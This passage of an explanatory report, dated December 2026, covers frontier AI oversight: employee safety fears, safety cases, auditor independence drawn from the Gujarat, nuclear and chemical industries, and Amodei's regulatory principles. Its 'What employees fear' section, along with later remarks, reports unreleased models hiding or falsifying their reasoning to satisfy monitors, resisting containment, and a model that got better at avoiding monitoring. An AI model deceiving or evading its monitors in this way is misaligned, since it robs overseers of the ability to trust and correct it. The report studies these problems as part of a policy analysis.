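Anthropic's share price was also volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a closing price of $121.04 on 3 December, an increase of 64% in eight days. The shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, too few to establish the normal daily gain that the recall studies relied on. Careful readers of the prospectus already knew about the delay, so there was less news on 30 November than the headlines suggested. The price data therefore show only that the announcement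 didn't cause an obvious collapse.

### What employees fear

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely.

Mills's sources described models far stronger than anything on sale, which researchers had found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

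OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delayed pretraining. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the unreleased models are hard to control.

The report's two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, can't show how many employees agree. Anthropic alone has about 5,300. People who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a journalist, but employees who own shares have a reason to keep quiet, because they lose money if the public panics.

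One option under discussion is to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. A company could still sell what such a model produces, for example in science or business, so it would lose less money by withholding it. But keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as the Hugging Face break-in showed and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills.

### Going ahead without proof of safety

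In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a prediction on the forum LessWrong about whether AI companies would produce high-assurance safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, which others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A high-assurance case would have to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe was very low, such as a fraction of a percent.

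Greenblatt thought companies were unlikely to be able to make a safety case if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. They would have to protect the model's weights against the most capable governments and rule out the possibility that the model was only pretending to share their aims. Both problems were unsolved, and he doubted AI could help solve them quickly enough. He also expected that a company without a safety case would go ahead anyway, because it would lose its position if it stopped while its competitors continued.

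So far the record mostly fits his prediction. Anthropic admits that its tests are limited and raised its own estimate of misalignment risk in August, yet it has released several models since. It also no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead. OpenAI released Astra even though the model had become better at avoiding monitoring. Each time either company paused, it waited for better safeguards and decided for itself when they were good enough. Neither said it would wait for a high-assurance case.

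But Greenblatt was writing about much more powerful systems. A company that releases today's models without near-certain proof of safety may be acting reasonably, because the benefits are large and the harm from a failure would probably be limited. The same company might be stricter if it believed that a model could take over. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. His statement doesn't cover the harder case, in which the company thinks safety is possible but can't show that a particular model is safe.

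The companies have also shown more restraint than a cynic would expect. Anthropic gave up months of its lead with Mythos, and OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to sell. The strongest evidence against Greenblatt's view would be a company that indefinitely stopped selling and using a valuable model because it couldn't prove the model safe, even while a competitor went ahead. Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but OpenAI was selling a more capable replacement within two months.

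## Which outside checks make a company's safety judgement more reliable?

When Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or training in 2026, each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue. An outside assessor can correct a company's judgement, but may be reluctant to if the company chooses and pays the assessor. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

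### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, so a plant could shop around for a favourable report. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

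In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) picked about half of 473 plants at random, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, while the other plants paid their auditors about 24,000 on average. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate.

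Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest people.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to make a typical plant cleaner than about 58% of the others if pollution followed a bell curve. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

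Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. But the experiment shows that a certificate and the threat of a ban don't make auditors honest if their income depends on pleasing the company.

Rechecking matters because it makes lying risky. Suppose an auditor gains G from a false report and loses L if somebody discovers it, which happens with probability c. Honesty pays if

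G < cL

When c is 20%, the loss has to be more than five times the gain. G could be large for an AI evaluator because only a few companies build frontier models, and losing one client could remove a large part of the evaluator's income.

It's also harder to recheck an AI evaluation than a pollution reading. For example, two honest groups got different results when they tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist Rahman, in which somebody secretly changes what the auditor is meant to measure and sees whether the auditor reports it. AI developers could do this by planting a flaw in a model, as Anthropic did when it tested whether AI agents could find a hidden goal. A regulator could give evaluators such a model without warning, which would test their skill as well as their honesty.

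### Nuclear plants and chemical companies

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO's teams include staff from other plants, who know what to look for. A bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs and embarrass its managers in front of their peers.

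INPO can also take its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had done so twice by 2000, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. They cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His judgement is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because no comparable group of American plants operated without INPO, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

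The chemical industry tried to regulate itself with less outside pressure. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989, the industry's American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

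Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. A company could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to verify it. The association hadn't expelled anyone for breaking the codes, an approach a board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason was that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

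King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care up to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. The whole industry cut its emissions by nearly half, but members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. Members were no longer slower when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the programme may have done no harm, but they found no sign that it made its members cleaner.

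Members of Responsible Care continued at about their old pace after 1990, while the rest of the industry sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it.

The industry later strengthened the programme by replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, a representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes usually have impartial checks and pressure from outside, such as the threat of government regulation.

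Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies dominate it, and an accident at one would hurt them all. But government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so they could share safety lessons without worrying much about losing customers. AI developers compete fiercely, and they have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a nuclear operator's licence.

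### Who checks AI companies now?

The table shows the main arrangements for checking frontier AI companies in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor? | What can the assessor see? | Does it cover internal use? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Usually the company | What the company agrees to show | Sometimes | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Roughly what an employee sees | Yes | The company |
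| White House Accord | The company, in practice | Whatever the company allows | Only if the company chooses | The company |
| California and New York laws | They don't require an outside assessor | Mainly published documents and incident reports | Partly | The company |
| EU AI Act | The company at first, but the European Commission can step in | The Commission can demand access to the model | Mostly not | The Commission can order a model off the market |

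Outside testers have found dangers that companies missed, but they depend on the company for access. OpenAI, for example, limited what METR and Redwood Research could study after the Hugging Face attack. A company can also decline to invite a critical tester back, which gives testers a reason to soften their criticism even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with such evaluators, according to Amodei.

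An outside review at Anthropic that autumn shows why deeper access is useful. WPXI reported that the company invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate from published test scores. But METR was studying the company's rate of progress, not judging whether a particular model was safe, and it had no power to stop a release.

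An embedded evaluator might also notice when one part of a company doesn't know what another has found, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who talked to both teams there might have made the connection, or might have missed it, as OpenAI's own managers did.

People who work closely with a company may also start to see things its way. Duflo and colleagues mention psychologists who think auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can at least reduce this problem. For embedded evaluators, that would mean having someone other than the company assign and pay them. The Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the government had excellent access, but Boeing paid them.

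Even independent insiders need the power to act, or support from somebody who has it. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision, in which government staff examine a bank's records and question its managers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They had noticed serious problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time.

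### A promise to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Accord is voluntary, and Scripps News describes it as a commitment by the companies to police their own models.

The Accord improves on early Responsible Care by including outside auditors from the start. But like early Responsible Care, it can't be legally enforced when a company breaks its word. King and Lenox's results are also a reason not to treat a signature as evidence of safety. Companies with a bad record may be especially keen to join, because they benefit most from sharing the reputation of careful companies.

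Amodei trusts informal pressure more than King and Lenox's results would justify. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. This pressure could well work for practices that recruits can see, such as publishing safety research, but it is less likely to work for decisions that companies keep secret.

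*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation" by big technology companies to solve the whole problem. He argues that a single careless company can endanger the public, however safely the others operate.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* treats both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency measures.

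Publishing this information can make other checks possible, though it doesn't stop a dangerous release. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government. They noted that the same study would be almost impossible in many industries. If AI companies reported incidents in a consistent way, researchers could eventually study whether companies with embedded evaluators had fewer incidents.

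California's penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also lets the company decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, would also have required companies to engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. But each company would still have picked its own evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did.

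The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

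But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so the Commission may act too late. The Act also mainly concerns models on the European market, so it probably wouldn't cover a research model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation. The first would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training or internally using a new frontier model. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

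The second principle would require government agencies or testers they license to test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. OpenAI's earlier proposal would have given the evaluator no power to block a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

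The power to block a release would help even if the government's tests were no better than the company's. In the earlier example, tests missed 10% of hazardous systems and companies released 19%. If a regulator saw every result and blocked every system the tests had shown to be hazardous, only the undetected 10% would be released. To get below 10%, the regulator would have to find hazardous systems the company had missed, and catching half of them would reduce the share to 5%.

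The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory. They could work for the government or for private organisations it licensed. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, so a licence alone wouldn't make private evaluators independent. If each company could choose and pay its own evaluator, the licence would show only that the evaluator was qualified.

The fourth principle is a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as suggesting "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could extend the wait. Safety research would probably be exempt. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily.

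Suppose a company takes T days to build a new generation of models with help from the previous one, and must wait w days before the new model can help in turn. The number of generations a year is then

365 / (T + w)

With no waiting period, the company builds about two generations a year if T is 180 days, and about 18 if AI reduces T to 20 days. A 14-day wait would lower the 18 to about 11, and a 90-day wait would lower it to about three. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast AI became at research. The formula assumes that each generation depends on the one before it, so a company that kept making progress with older models during the wait could move somewhat faster.

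Finally, Amodei wants an agency to set safety and security requirements for each level of capability. The agency could then block the training or use of models that were too capable for their safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, adds that Anthropic's head wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would also remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Otherwise, passing an official test could protect a company from lawsuits over dangers it knew the test had missed.

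### Could a regulator judge a frontier model?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they fear that companies would continue dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem with official tests, because a regulator that ran the companies' own tests would miss the same dangers, and the public might trust the result more than it deserved.

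But a regulator can still act on dangers that tests do reveal. It can also require a company to show that a model is safe enough, so that doubt counts against releasing it. This stricter standard might also block many harmless models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that most of the institutions that would judge these cases don't exist yet.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak and says that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. In the example above, a company with a 90-day wait would still speed up from two generations a year to more than three. But Yoon slightly overstates his case, because under the fifth principle an agency could block a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up. How much that would slow companies down depends on where the agency set the limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative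 Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence.

### Who would control the regulator?

A regulator may start to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the whole plan would fail if the regulator did. He also expects big companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. David Sacks, in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), predicts "pure regulatory capture" and complains that American regulators take years to approve new aircraft and medicines.

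Hot Air claims that Anthropic and its associates effectively control the organisations that would carry out evaluations. It offers little evidence for this, but the field is small, and many evaluators and developers have worked together or received money from the same donors. The remedies that worked in Gujarat would also help here. A regulator could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into, and recheck some of their work. It could also exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company they were evaluating.

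Whether the rules would keep newcomers out depends partly on whom they cover. Hot Air quotes a complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal also limited coverage to companies above a certain size, such as those with more than $500 million in AI revenue. That would exempt most startups, though a company approaching that size would have to prepare for the cost of complying.

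Anthropic's lobbying has also made critics doubt that it wants strict rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is a draft that leaked in October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger.

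Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company ultimately wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to write into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. The quickest test would be Bullock's suggestion that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

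### Would China follow?

American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by three months and didn't affect Chinese companies, it would use up that lead in two to four generations.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if those models arrived later. Amodei also wants to slow China down by blocking its access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, and by protecting American models from theft. He argues this would give American companies time to be careful. But it may also make Chinese cooperation less likely. Hot Air reports that the state-run *Global Times* called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", and that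 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering".

American regulation would still reduce some risks even if China refused to follow. For example, it could make an American company's own agents less likely to break into somebody's computers. It would do much less to stop a criminal who could download a Chinese model with similar abilities.

Congress may take up the question soon. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.
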